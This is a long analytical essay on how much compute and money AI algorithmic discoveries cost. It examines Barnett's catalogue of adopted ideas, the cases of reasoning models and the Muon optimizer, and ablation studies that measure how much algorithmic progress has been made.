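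The catalogue can't show cheap ideas becoming rarer relative to expensive ones, because almost all of its entries are cheap by the $1 million test. The most expensive is a 2024 paper on multi-token prediction, in which a model learns to predict several words at once. It used 3.85 × 10²³ operations, which would cost between $460,000 and $2.2 million at the prices that Denain and Wu assume. Each of the other 35 entries would cost less than $1 million even at the top of that price range, though a few older ones may have cost more than that when compute was more expensive.

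A typical idea may soon cost close to $1 million or more to develop. Barnett calculates that if the trend continues, the median idea with a measurable cost will take 10²⁴ operations in 2028. Allowing for cheaper compute by then, that would cost roughly $0.5 million to $2.6 million.

### Cheap innovations by year

Seeing any change within the catalogue requires a stricter limit. Barnett considers a hypothetical regulator who capped researchers' compute at the amount used to train GPT-2, under which they could still have developed about half of the ideas. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019) gives GPT-2's reported training time as a week on 32 of Google's AI chips. In Barnett's appendix, 18 of the 36 ideas fall below 10²¹ operations, so that limit is a reasonable stand-in for the GPT-2 cap. At modern prices, 10²¹ operations cost $1,200 to $5,600.

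| Year of publication | Ideas in the catalogue | Negligible compute | Measured, below 10²¹ | 10²¹ to 10²³ | Above 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2018 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2019 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2020 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2022 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2024 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

Up to 2022, 15 of 22 adopted ideas took either fewer than 10²¹ operations or a negligible amount of compute to develop. Three of six did in 2023, and none of eight did in 2024.

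Barnett's other cap would limit researchers to hardware equivalent to eight H100s. He finds that it too would have allowed about half of the ideas, but he has hardware figures for only 23 of them, none from 2024.

The 2024 numbers could mean that ideas needing very little compute to develop are running out, but they could also reflect larger budgets. Barnett finds that researchers with more hardware used more operations, and he thinks the growth in hardware probably explains at least part of the growth in compute used.

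If cheap discoveries are running out, even the cheapest ones should get more expensive. The cheapest 2024 entry is DeepSeek's method for balancing work in a mixture-of-experts model, a type of model that sends each word through only a few of its many subnetworks. Training has to keep those subnetworks about equally busy, and DeepSeek managed this without the extra error signal that developers normally add. The experiments took 2.76 × 10²¹ operations, or about $3,300 to $15,500 at modern prices. That is more than the cheapest entry of any year from 2019 to 2023, but a small research group could still afford it.

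### Why the last years are undercounted

Organisations take time to adopt each other's ideas. Developers have to notice a paper, believe it, test the method at a larger scale and wait for their next training run. Warp specialization, a way of dividing work inside a chip, appeared in 2014, more than ten years before the release of DeepSeek-V3, which used it.

Multi-query attention reduces the memory a model needs. According to Epoch AI, its benefits were not obvious when researchers introduced it in 2019, because they tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not much of a constraint. It became important only as models grew, and later models such as Google's PaLM used it. A catalogue of important discoveries compiled in 2020 would probably have left it out.

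This effect can be strong. Suppose researchers publish ten useful, very cheap ideas every year, and developers adopt one of the ten within a year, five within two years and eight within four. A catalogue of adopted ideas compiled at the end of 2024 would then contain eight ideas from 2021, five from 2023 and one from 2024. Cheap ideas would seem to be becoming rarer, even though researchers published the same number every year.

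A company can avoid most of this delay when it adopts its own ideas, which helps explain why so many entries from 2024 are expensive. Five of the eight are DeepSeek's own work, and a sixth is Meta's study to choose the size of Llama 3. These companies had the resources to run large experiments and could use the results directly in their models. Barnett also warns that developers tend to cite their own organisation's work.

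Some of the eight are not really new, either. One is DeepSeek's test of fill-in-the-middle training, in which a model learns to supply missing text between two passages. OpenAI researchers published that method in 2022. Another is DeepSeek's version of multi-token prediction. The catalogue already includes that method from a paper published eight months earlier.

A better comparison would give ideas from each year the same time to be adopted. For example, researchers could count the 2021 ideas in use by the end of 2023 and the 2024 ideas in use by the end of 2026, but they could not get the 2024 count from Barnett's catalogue. For cheap ideas by outsiders, 2022 is probably the last year with a reasonably full count, and that count may still grow.

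### Failed experiments and missing ideas

Barnett's totals all leave out failed attempts, as his Transformer figure does. Records from entire model projects suggest how much is missing. For Olmo 3, an open language model, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) finds that experiments, failed runs and other development work took 82 percent of all compute, so counting only the final runs would understate the total by a factor of about five. For Moshi, a speech model, *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) reports that final training took less than 4 percent of the project's compute. But failed experiments took only 10 percent, so most of the remainder was useful work or at least completed research.

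Neither project measured the cost of finding one idea, so the correction for failed experiments could be small or large. If failures are a tenth of the compute behind an idea, including them raises its cost by about 11 percent. If the published experiments are only a fifth of the total, the cost rises fivefold. A fivefold increase would bring the median entry for 2024, which used 1.2 × 10²³ operations, from between $150,000 and $690,000 to between $0.7 million and $3.4 million, and would bring the compute cost of the Transformer paper to at most about $1,100. Failed experiments could therefore raise the cost of many recent ideas above $1 million while leaving the older ones far below it.

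Missing costs affect the growth rate less. If every idea cost five times as much as its paper suggests, costs would still have grown 2.53 times a year. The growth rate is wrong only if the share of costs missing from papers has changed, and there are signs that it has. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) estimates that developing an earlier group of models had about half the environmental impact of their final training. For Olmo 3, development used about 4.6 times as much compute as the final runs. The two studies measure somewhat different things, and *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* attributes the increase to extra stages of training. But if research on individual ideas has changed in the same way, its true cost has grown faster than Barnett's figures show.

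Entire projects also fail, and a catalogue of adopted ideas omits them. Suppose each project costs $100,000 and the success rate falls from one in ten to one in forty. The field's cost per success rises from $1 million to $4 million, but the catalogue still lists each adopted idea at $100,000. Depletion might look like this if researchers kept their experiments small but fewer of them succeeded, and Barnett's method could not detect it.

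Barnett also leaves out the earlier research behind each idea. The catalogue lists grouped-query attention at 1.91 × 10²¹ operations but has no entry for multi-query attention, which it generalises. He excludes most later large-scale tests too, which fits the definition of development compute, but he counts such tests when the original paper includes them. If recent papers include them more often, part of the measured increase comes from a change in what researchers publish.

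The catalogue also omits areas where cheap discoveries since 2023 may be most likely. It covers no closed models and no post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems. Barnett suspects that post-training experiments have cost less than pretraining experiments, but notes that this may not last as companies spend more on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. The catalogue also lacks Muon and test-time compute, two of the best-known advances since 2023.

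The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's page for Barnett's study calls it "some initial work", and Barnett suggests extending it to other open models and to post-training, and interviewing researchers about their failed experiments. The later studies of Olmo 3 and Moshi provide part of what he wanted by measuring the compute that doesn't show in final results, but they don't divide it among individual ideas.

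Barnett also proposes comparing the compute used to develop each idea with its compute-equivalent gain, but his catalogue does not include those gains. Adoption shows that an idea was worth using, not how much it helped, and a developer may adopt a change that saves only 1 percent. The size of the gain could matter a great deal, because *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that two changes could explain most algorithmic progress from 2017 to 2023. These were the move to the Transformer and Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind study of how to divide compute between a larger model and more training data. Both are in Barnett's catalogue, and the experiments for Chinchilla used about 2,600 times as much compute as those for the Transformer. If a few ideas account for most of the benefit, a trend fitted to the whole catalogue is weak evidence of how much compute the most valuable ideas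 take to develop.

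## Test-time compute and Muon as cases since 2023

Test-time compute and Muon are missing from Barnett's catalogue. Test-time compute means that a model uses more computation on each answer, usually by writing out long reasoning first. Muon is a new optimizer, a rule for turning training errors into changes to a model's weights. OpenAI, one of the best-funded companies in the field, was the first to show how much long reasoning could improve a model's answers. Muon came from a few people competing to train a tiny language model as fast as possible. To judge whether either was a cheap, high-impact discovery, we need to know what its inventors found, what the search cost, how large the gain was and how long the discovery had already been possible.

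### How a model learns to reason at length

By 2022, chain-of-thought prompting had shown that models answer many questions better when they write out the steps. But a prompted model imitates the reasoning in its training text, and most people publish their solutions without the false starts and checks that led to them. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model it had trained to reason well using reinforcement learning, but kept most of the details secret. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and described the training openly.

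In the basic procedure, a developer starts with a pretrained language model and a large set of problems whose answers a program can check, such as math questions with known answers or coding tasks with automatic tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem, and the program marks each one right or wrong. Training then adjusts the weights to make the words in the right attempts slightly more likely and the words in the wrong ones slightly less likely. The developer repeats this many times.

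If the model gets two of eight attempts at a problem right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.25. Each right attempt is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. Training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, and these differences set the size of each adjustment. The individual steps aren't scored, but attempts in which the model checks a result or abandons a failing approach reach the right answer more often, so training reinforces those habits, and the reasoning grows longer because longer reasoning scores higher.

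By the same arithmetic, the method needs a capable model to start from. If all eight attempts are wrong, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem one time in ten has a 57 percent chance of getting at least one of eight attempts right, compared with less than 1 percent for a model that solves it one time in a thousand.

Accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of the computation used for an answer. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who studies AI scaling, estimated from OpenAI's charts that using 100 times as much computation per answer raised o1's score on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American school students, from about 20 to 80 percent. Each tenfold increase therefore added about 30 points, and the second 30 points took ten times as much extra computation as the first. The gains must shrink as scores approach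 100 percent.

More reinforcement learning also helped, but only about half as much. Ord estimates that a 100-fold increase raised the score from about 33 to 66 percent. He had to infer these multiples because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the charts' horizontal axes, so the slopes are approximate.

### How much reasoning adds

Epoch AI estimated the compute-equivalent gain as how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o, o1's probable base model, would have needed to match o1's scores. It fitted an S-shaped curve relating OpenAI models' scores to their pretraining compute, then read off the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of doctorate-level science, the gain was about 9-fold. Early reasoning models also had gains of around 10-fold on two mathematics tests, MATH level 5 and a mock version of AIME.

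Epoch AI compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can reason at length before it answers. The gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. With the longest reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as high on the mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's models gained more on the mock AIME than on MATH, while Anthropic's gained more on MATH.

Even the central figure of 10 is uncertain, because outsiders have to guess which models to compare. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may contain improvements unrelated to reasoning, which would inflate the estimate. The fitted curve, however, makes the estimate too low. Newer models in a family use better methods as well as more compute, so the curve overstates the effect of compute and understates how much is needed to match a reasoning model.

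Reasoning also helps on a wide range of tests, though by very different amounts. Epoch AI compared scores from matched pairs of models on the tests in its database that had them. About 10 percent of these tests showed essentially no improvement, and most of the others improved by more than five percentage points. Reasoning models barely stood out in creative writing or in identifying where a photograph was taken. Developers tend to build tests from questions with checkable answers, which suit a method trained on such answers. The gain in mathematics and science therefore passes the threshold of 3 for a very large gain, but the average gain across everything people use models for is probably lower.

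Part of the gain comes from better training and part from longer answers. For the Claude models, Epoch AI found that the two contributed about equally. Because the gains multiply, splitting a tenfold gain evenly means a gain of about 3.2 times from each. Ord attributes more of the gain to length. In a comparison he examined, reasoning models did somewhat better than the original model at the same length, but most of the improvement came from answers about 30 times as long. Epoch AI's split doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of training, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor even with extended reasoning off.

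### What reasoning cost to find and costs to run

OpenAI has published no figure for the cost of developing o1. Ord estimates that the total training cost of the first reasoning models was roughly 1.01 times that of the models they started from. Epoch AI is more cautious and thinks the extra compute was most likely below 20 percent. It later estimated, speculatively, that o1 took 4 × 10²⁵ operations in total. One percent of that would cost $0.5 million to $2 million at the prices used so far, and 20 percent would cost $10 million to $40 million.

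Ord's low estimate therefore puts o1 right at the threshold for "cheap", but it covers only the training that produced the finished model. If final training was as small a share of the compute used to develop o1 as it was of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, the low estimate rises to between $5 million and $20 million, well above both the $1 million and 1 percent thresholds. The real share could be much lower or higher. The compute could have been cheap, but nobody outside OpenAI can show that it was, and researchers' salaries add to the cost.

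More is known about the cost of DeepSeek-R1 than of o1, but R1 is a worse test of discovery because it came after o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of its guess for o1, and most of that went into the underlying model, DeepSeek-V3. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes the reinforcement learning for R1 as much smaller than pretraining. If the reinforcement learning took at most 5 percent of the total, it cost no more than $250,000 to $1 million. Several other companies also produced reasoning models within months of o1. But they all knew that the approach worked, as did the academics who nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, so their costs are weak evidence of what OpenAI spent.

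Test-time compute makes models much more expensive to run. Ord argues that if most of the improvement requires answers 30 times as long, the developer pays 30 times as much each time the model is used at that level of ability. A company can spread the one-time expense of training over more customers, but the cost of running the model grows with each customer. He also says that leading developers already spend more on running their models than on training them.

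An invented example shows when this outweighs the saving in training. Suppose long reasoning has a gain of 10, raises training cost by 1 percent and makes each answer 30 times as expensive. A model trained with 10 times the compute instead would be about 3.2 times as large, by the usual rule for dividing compute between model size and data, and its answers would cost more by the same factor. The larger model is cheaper overall if serving the original model without long reasoning would cost more than a third as much as training it. A company that used long reasoning for every request would soon pass that point.

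Developers can reserve extended reasoning for hard problems, because some models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also work without it. Smaller models can also learn to reason from a larger model's answers. R1 uses 37 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) for each word and scores 79.8 percent on the AIME math exam. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output scores 55.5 percent with about a fifth of the computation per word. A 32-billion-parameter model trained the same way scores 72.6 percent but saves little computation.

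More reinforcement learning can also replace some of the extra length. Ord estimates that ten times as much of it brings the same improvement as making answers three times as long. When reinforcement learning took 1 percent of training compute, a tenfold increase raised total training compute by only about 9 percent. Once it takes as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI had already reached that stage by July 2025, according to a chart it published with its Grok 4 model. Ord concluded in October 2025 that cheap gains from reinforcement learning were nearly over and that further progress would depend mainly on longer, costlier answers.

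Several people who replied to Ord rejected his premise that larger pretraining runs no longer brought worthwhile gains. One pointed out that GPT-4.5 had scored ten times as high as GPT-4 on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, and argued that OpenAI had turned to reinforcement learning simply because it offered more improvement per dollar at the time. Another cited an argument that GPT-4.5 used only about three times as much compute as the models people compared it with, and that this increase was too small to judge the effect of a hundredfold one. Ord answered that GPT-4 had impressed people far more on its release than GPT-4.5 did. Epoch AI expected high returns from reasoning for at least another year, because the approach was new and developers had probably not yet made many of the easy improvements.

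This dispute is about how far developers can push the method, and it doesn't change what the method cost to discover. It does show a weakness in the compute-equivalent gain, which counts training compute but ignores the compute used to generate answers. By that measure, o1 looks like a tenfold improvement at almost no cost. For a company with many users, the improvement was smaller, and the company had to keep paying for the extra compute behind each answer.

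### Why reasoning models arrived in 2024

The techniques behind o1 were already known. Game-playing programs had long played better when they had more time to search before each move. Ord cites a 2021 estimate by Jones, who studied board games, that a system needs roughly 1,000 times as much computation per decision to match the effect of 100 times as much training. Reinforcement learning is decades older than language models, and chain-of-thought prompting had been public for more than two years when o1 was released. Researchers could have proposed combining these ideas in 2022.

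But few could have made them work, because the method can't use problems that the starting model never solves. Models good enough at mathematics for the method to work probably appeared only around 2023, and a few companies owned them. The real delay may therefore have been a year or two. This fits the hypothesis that larger models make new cheap ideas workable, as they did with chain-of-thought prompting. It also means that the low cost of the final step depends on the tens of millions of dollars already spent on the base model.

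### How Muon changes an update

Muon needed no such model. Most of a language model's weights are in large tables of numbers called matrices, and each training step adds a small update to each matrix. AdamW, the long-standing default, treats every weight separately, even though the weights in a matrix work together. It divides the average of the recent corrections to a weight by their typical size.

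Muon treats the matrix as a whole. Any update combines separate directions, each with its own strength. Keller Jordan, who led Muon's development, observed that a few strong directions usually dominate. He suspects that the weak ones also carry useful information, which training then makes little use of. Muon makes all the strengths nearly equal before it changes the weights.

A matrix with two rows and two columns is enough to show how. Take this update:

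| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Row 2 | 4 | 5 |

Multiplying the update matrix by the input (1, 1) gives (9, 9), so the strength in that direction is 9. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1), a strength of 1. Without Muon, training would change the model's response to the first kind of input nine times as much as its response to the second.

Muon first divides the matrix by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, here about 9.06, which brings the strengths down to 0.994 and 0.110. It then applies the Newton-Schulz iteration five times. Each time, it replaces the matrix X with

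3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. This leaves the directions alone and changes each strength s to 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. When s is small, the first term dominates and s more than triples. When s is close to 1, the other terms hold it back.

| Step | Strength in direction (1, 1) | Strength in direction (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.994 | 0.110 |
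| 1 | 0.706 | 0.374 |
| 2 | 1.108 | 1.053 |
| 3 | 0.714 | 0.682 |
| 4 | 1.098 | 1.134 |
| 5 | 0.703 | 0.753 |

The strengths start at a ratio of 9 to 1 and end almost equal. The final matrix has about 0.73 on the diagonal and −0.02 elsewhere. The strengths never settle at exactly 1, because Jordan chose coefficients that raise weak directions quickly and found that final strengths between about 0.7 and 1.3 did no harm. Singular value decomposition, a standard method, would make the strengths exactly equal, but it is far too slow to run at every training step. Newton-Schulz uses only matrix multiplication, which AI chips do very fast, and it works with low-precision numbers.

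Muon's extra computation is small when each training step covers a lot of text. It is at most 5m / B of the normal computation, where m is the width of the model and B is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in each step. For the small model on which Jordan developed Muon, this limit is 5 × 768 / 524,288, or 0.7 percent. For Meta's largest Llama 3 model, it would be 0.5 percent. *Dion* (2025) points out that the second figure assumes that no two chips do the same work, but existing software for running Muon across many chips could not avoid this duplication.

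### What Muon cost to find

Muon comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the least time on eight H100 chips. According to the contest's record table in *modded-nanogpt*, the best time with AdamW was 31.4 minutes in June 2024. On 4 October, Muon cut it to 24.9 minutes, 1.26 times as fast. A week later, improvements to Muon lowered it to 22.3 minutes. *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports a 1.35-fold improvement from the optimizer.

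At the chip prices used so far, a 24.9-minute run costs $5 to $10, so a thousand failed attempts of that length would have cost no more than $10,000. Jordan's team also trained a larger, 1.5-billion-parameter model to the level of the largest GPT-2. This took 10 hours with Muon and 13.3 hours with AdamW, and the team says reaching that level cost $175.

Muon probably cost less than $1 million, even including salaries. Four months passed between the AdamW record and the first Muon record, and seven people are credited with the work. If all seven had worked on it full-time for those four months, at the $350,000 annual salary assumed earlier, their pay would have totaled about $820,000. The actual effort was probably much smaller, so Muon almost certainly counts as cheap by the definitions used here.

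The field as a whole spent far more, counting failed projects. Wen and colleagues list ten recent optimizers, including Muon, whose developers claimed speedups of 1.4 to 3 times over AdamW. Jordan says the research literature is full of optimizers that supposedly beat AdamW but that nobody adopted.

Muon could also have been discovered years earlier. Researchers published early forms of the Newton-Schulz method around 1970, and in 2015 Carlson and colleagues trained neural networks with updates whose directions all had equal strength. Without its memory of past steps, Shampoo, an optimizer from 2018, produces nearly the same update as Muon. In 2022, Tuddenham and colleagues came even closer, but they evened out the directions before averaging over recent steps, while Muon does it afterwards, and they used a slow, exact method to do so. In their best experiments, a well-tuned older optimizer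 beat theirs.

So a gain may have gone unclaimed for two to nine years in one of the most heavily studied parts of machine learning, which is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the efficient-market argument. The many false claims help explain the delay. When most announced improvements turn out to be worthless, a company has little reason to test the next one, and a good idea that looks unimpressive at first is easy to abandon. A contest partly solves this problem. If AdamW had been as good as Muon, any competitor could have set a new record by switching back to it, but none of the seven people who set the next 12 records did so.

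### How the gain changes with model size

A speedup in a 25-minute contest might not carry over to a model that takes months to train. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) at Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, made the first serious attempt to test this in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*. They found that the original Muon lost much of its advantage in larger models and longer runs.

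One reason was that some weights kept growing until the number format could no longer store them accurately. The team fixed this with weight decay, a standard part of AdamW that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The other reason was that large matrices changed too slowly. In a matrix whose longer side has n entries, a typical entry in Muon's update is 1/√n, which is 1/32 for a side of 1,024 and 1/128 for a side of 16,384. Liu and colleagues multiplied each update by 0.2√n, which makes it about as large as AdamW's and lets developers keep their AdamW settings. The weight-decay experiment, three runs of an 800-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, would cost between $1,800 and $7,200 at current prices.

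With both fixes, Liu and colleagues trained models of 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters and found that Muon needed about 52 percent of AdamW's compute to reach the same loss (error in predicting text), a 1.9-fold gain in efficiency. They then trained Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 16 billion parameters for each token. For comparison, they trained the same model with AdamW on 1.2 trillion tokens. At that point, Moonlight led by 37.2 to 29.3 percent on a programming test and by 19.8 to 16.1 percent on MATH. The two were level on a broad test of knowledge, and the AdamW model was ahead on a set of hard reasoning tasks.

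Wen and colleagues reached a much less favourable result later in 2025. They compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters and tuned each with unusual care, changing one setting at a time and keeping the best value until nothing improved. In a recipe that many earlier papers had used, changing only the learning rate, which controls the size of each step, made AdamW up to twice as fast. Much of the reported progress in optimizers had come from comparing new ones with a badly tuned AdamW.

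No optimizer gave a speedup of more than 1.4 times over Wen and colleagues' well-tuned version of AdamW. Muon's advantage shrank as models grew, to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, it no longer showed up in ten practical tests, where Muon averaged 66.98 percent and AdamW 67.15 percent. Wen and colleagues used 16 runs to predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

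The AdamW settings may explain part of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues searched for good ones but used a learning rate of about 0.0009 for their 545-million-parameter model, while Wen and colleagues found that the best rates for a model of almost the same size were between 0.004 and 0.008. The two groups used different data and model designs, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that the AdamW models at Moonshot could have trained faster. Wen and colleagues also object to comparing models partway through training, as Liu and colleagues did with Moonlight and its twin, because the ranking of two optimizers can reverse near the end.

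The formulas that Liu and colleagues fitted to their results also suggest that Muon's gain shrinks as compute grows. The loss is 2.506 × C⁻⁰·⁰⁵² for Muon and 2.608 × C⁻⁰·⁰⁵⁴ for AdamW, where C is training compute. AdamW starts out worse but improves slightly faster, so Muon's gain shrinks by about 8 percent with each tenfold increase in compute. If that continued from their largest test run to a run of 10²⁵ operations, the gain would fall from 1.9 to about 1.3. This is a long extrapolation from models that differed only 16-fold in compute, and because of rounding in the two exponents alone, the gain could be anywhere from 1.1 to 1.6.

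Wen and colleagues' results may in turn understate Muon. As models grew, they readjusted only the learning rate for Muon, and at 1.2 billion parameters they ran a full search to check the predicted settings only for AdamW. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found that Muon's gain stayed at about 1.4 up to 1.4 billion parameters when its learning rate and weight decay were adjusted correctly for each model size. With a cruder rule that works well for AdamW, the gain fell below 1.1 for the largest model. The way researchers adjust settings can therefore make the gain shrink as models grow, though nobody has shown that this happened in Wen and colleagues' study.

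Muon's advantage also depends on the amount of text in each training step. Larger steps let a developer use more chips at once and finish sooner, but beyond some size they waste data. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports that Muon offers a better trade-off between compute and time than AdamW, based on experiments with models of up to about 4 billion parameters. The steady gain of 1.4 was measured with small steps of 120,000 tokens, so it could be higher in commercial training, which uses larger steps.

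### Larger tests and use in commercial models

By mid-2026, much larger comparisons were available. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on two mixture-of-experts models, with 30 billion and 72 billion total parameters. The runs used up to about 5 × 10²² operations, roughly eight times the compute at which Wen and colleagues expected Muon to fall behind. Muon matched or beat AdamW on both models and kept improving with larger training steps, while AdamW did not. This counts against their prediction, although they made it for a different type of model trained on less text per parameter.

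Commercial use of Muon is now widespread. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 with a variant of Muon on 15.5 trillion tokens, using about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that the run had no loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in error that can ruin weeks of training. Z.ai used Muon for GLM-4.5. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) finds that the developers of recent open frontier mixture-of-experts models have settled on Muon for the weight matrices.

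Adoption is evidence that Muon helps, but it doesn't show how much, because nobody trains a second Kimi K2 with AdamW for comparison. If AdamW needed 1.4 times as much compute at that size, it would have taken another 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, costing $1.5 million to $6 million. Muon would then have saved more than a hundred times as much compute in that one run as was spent on finding it.

Muon's advantage over AdamW has limits. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared them on small models by training time. Muon did better on image models and AdamW did better on language models, because Muon's extra calculations took up more than half of the training time. The study doesn't cover large or distributed training, where those calculations should take a much smaller share. Liu and colleagues found no benefit from using Muon to fine-tune a model pretrained with another optimizer.

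Together, the results suggest that Muon's gain in pretraining is between 1.1 and 1.9. The best-tuned comparisons support the lower half of that range, and the tests on larger models suggest that the gain is unlikely to disappear with size. Muon therefore probably passes the threshold of 1.2 for a large gain and falls well short of 3. Christiano expected finds of about this size to remain common for some years. At a historical pace of threefold progress a year, a gain of 1.4 equals about four months of progress.

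### Two successes and the rate of discovery

Muon shows that cheap, high-impact discoveries still happened after 2023. Reasoning models support the same conclusion only if OpenAI's undisclosed search for them was cheap. Both cases were chosen because they are well-known successes, so they can't show how often such discoveries happen.

Muon is only weak evidence that large, cheap discoveries are still as frequent as they were. Suppose they used to arrive at random, at an average rate of three a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one in 2024 and 2025 would have been 99.8 percent. If the rate had fallen to one every two years, a sixth of its former level, the chance would still have been 63 percent. Finding Muon in that period therefore raises the odds of the steady rate over the lower one by a factor of only about 1.6. Distinguishing between the two would take a count of all such discoveries,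 or a measure of total progress that doesn't depend on anyone noticing the individual ideas.

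## Measured algorithmic progress and the returns to research

Researchers can measure total algorithmic progress without counting individual discoveries. They can retrain models with and without known inventions, or fit a trend to the models that companies have released. If they also know how much effort went into research, they can estimate whether research is getting less productive.

### Retraining models without later inventions

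The most detailed experiments are in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT published in November 2025 and have since revised. They wanted to explain an earlier estimate that, by 2023, better methods had reduced the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000.

The researchers first ran ablations on a modern Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, removing or replacing one part of the model at a time and training it again. For each change, they adjusted the learning rate and measured the compute needed to reach a fixed loss, which gives a compute-equivalent gain for that part.

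| Modern part | What it replaces | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer's computation | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | The 2017 Transformer's encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | The older GeLU function | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | Below 1.05 |

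Three of these pass the threshold of 1.2 for a large gain, but their combined gain is much smaller than the separate results suggest. To recreate an early Transformer, the team reversed four changes at once: the function, the rescaling, the position encoding and the schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a total of 3.55, but the measured total was 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than in a Model T because the other parts were not built for it. A list of separately measured gains can therefore greatly overstate what the ideas achieve together.

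The team then compared the Transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that reads text one word at a time and carries a memory forward. They trained both designs at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters. They then extrapolated the results to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable model's training run in 2023. At that scale, the total gain over the LSTM is 3,360-fold.

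| Source of the gain | Factor | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6 | 12% |

The rebalancing is the Chinchilla result. Before 2022, many developers probably followed a rule from Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI that made large models too big for the amount of training text. Among the other changes, mixture-of-experts models contribute a factor of about 2, an estimate the team took from other papers. The rest contribute a factor of about 1.3.

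Christiano guessed that big jumps supply about 10 percent of progress on a log scale, but here two changes supply 88 percent. However, the comparison uses a plain LSTM of a kind available in 2012, so the Transformer gets credit for some improvements that other researchers made between the two. The comparison of EfficientZero with DQN had the same problem.

### How a gain grows with scale

The Transformer's share is so large because its advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. No model can predict text perfectly, so loss has a floor, which the team set at 1.9. The fitted loss above that floor, where C is training compute, is:

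LSTM: 39.7 × C⁻⁰·⁰⁶⁷

Early Transformer: 74.9 × C⁻⁰·⁰⁸⁹

Ten times as much compute reduces this excess loss by 14 percent for the LSTM and 19 percent for the Transformer. To keep matching a Transformer whose compute grows tenfold, an LSTM needs about 21 times its previous compute. The Transformer's compute advantage therefore roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in its compute.

By contrast, the Chinchilla gain is small at the scale of Kaplan's experiments, where the old and new rules give almost the same result, and grows with larger training runs. The table below applies the paper's formulas to three sizes of training run, with costs at the prices Denain and Wu assume.

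| Operations in one run | Transformer's gain over LSTM | Gain from rebalancing | Cost of the run today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | About 130 | 1.0 | $12 to $56 |
| 10²¹ | About 600 | 1.8 | $1,200 to $5,600 |
| 10²³ | About 2,700 | 7.3 | $120,000 to $560,000 |

A researcher who tested the new rule at 10¹⁹ operations would have seen no benefit and might have dropped it. At 10²¹ operations the benefit is obvious, and the run costs less than $6,000. The cheapest tests can therefore miss a good idea whose benefit depends on scale, even when a small budget is enough to reveal it. Other ideas may need much larger runs to show a benefit.

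As budgets grow, such ideas become easier to notice. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a 2026 article from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes a hypothetical world where nobody had invented the Transformer. In that world, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM so clearly by 2026 that somebody would discover it. This supports the hypothesis that larger models make new cheap discoveries possible.

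Measured progress can therefore also continue without any new discoveries. Suppose developers kept training the same mixture-of-experts Transformer with ever more compute. Its measured gain over an LSTM would grow by about 63 percent a year, while its gain over an ordinary Transformer would stay at a factor of 2. Part of the familiar threefold yearly progress may therefore come from using the Transformer, a 2017 idea, in larger training runs. For a model trained with only 10¹⁶ operations, the team estimates a total gain of perhaps 20-fold from 2012 to 2023, or about 1.3-fold a year.

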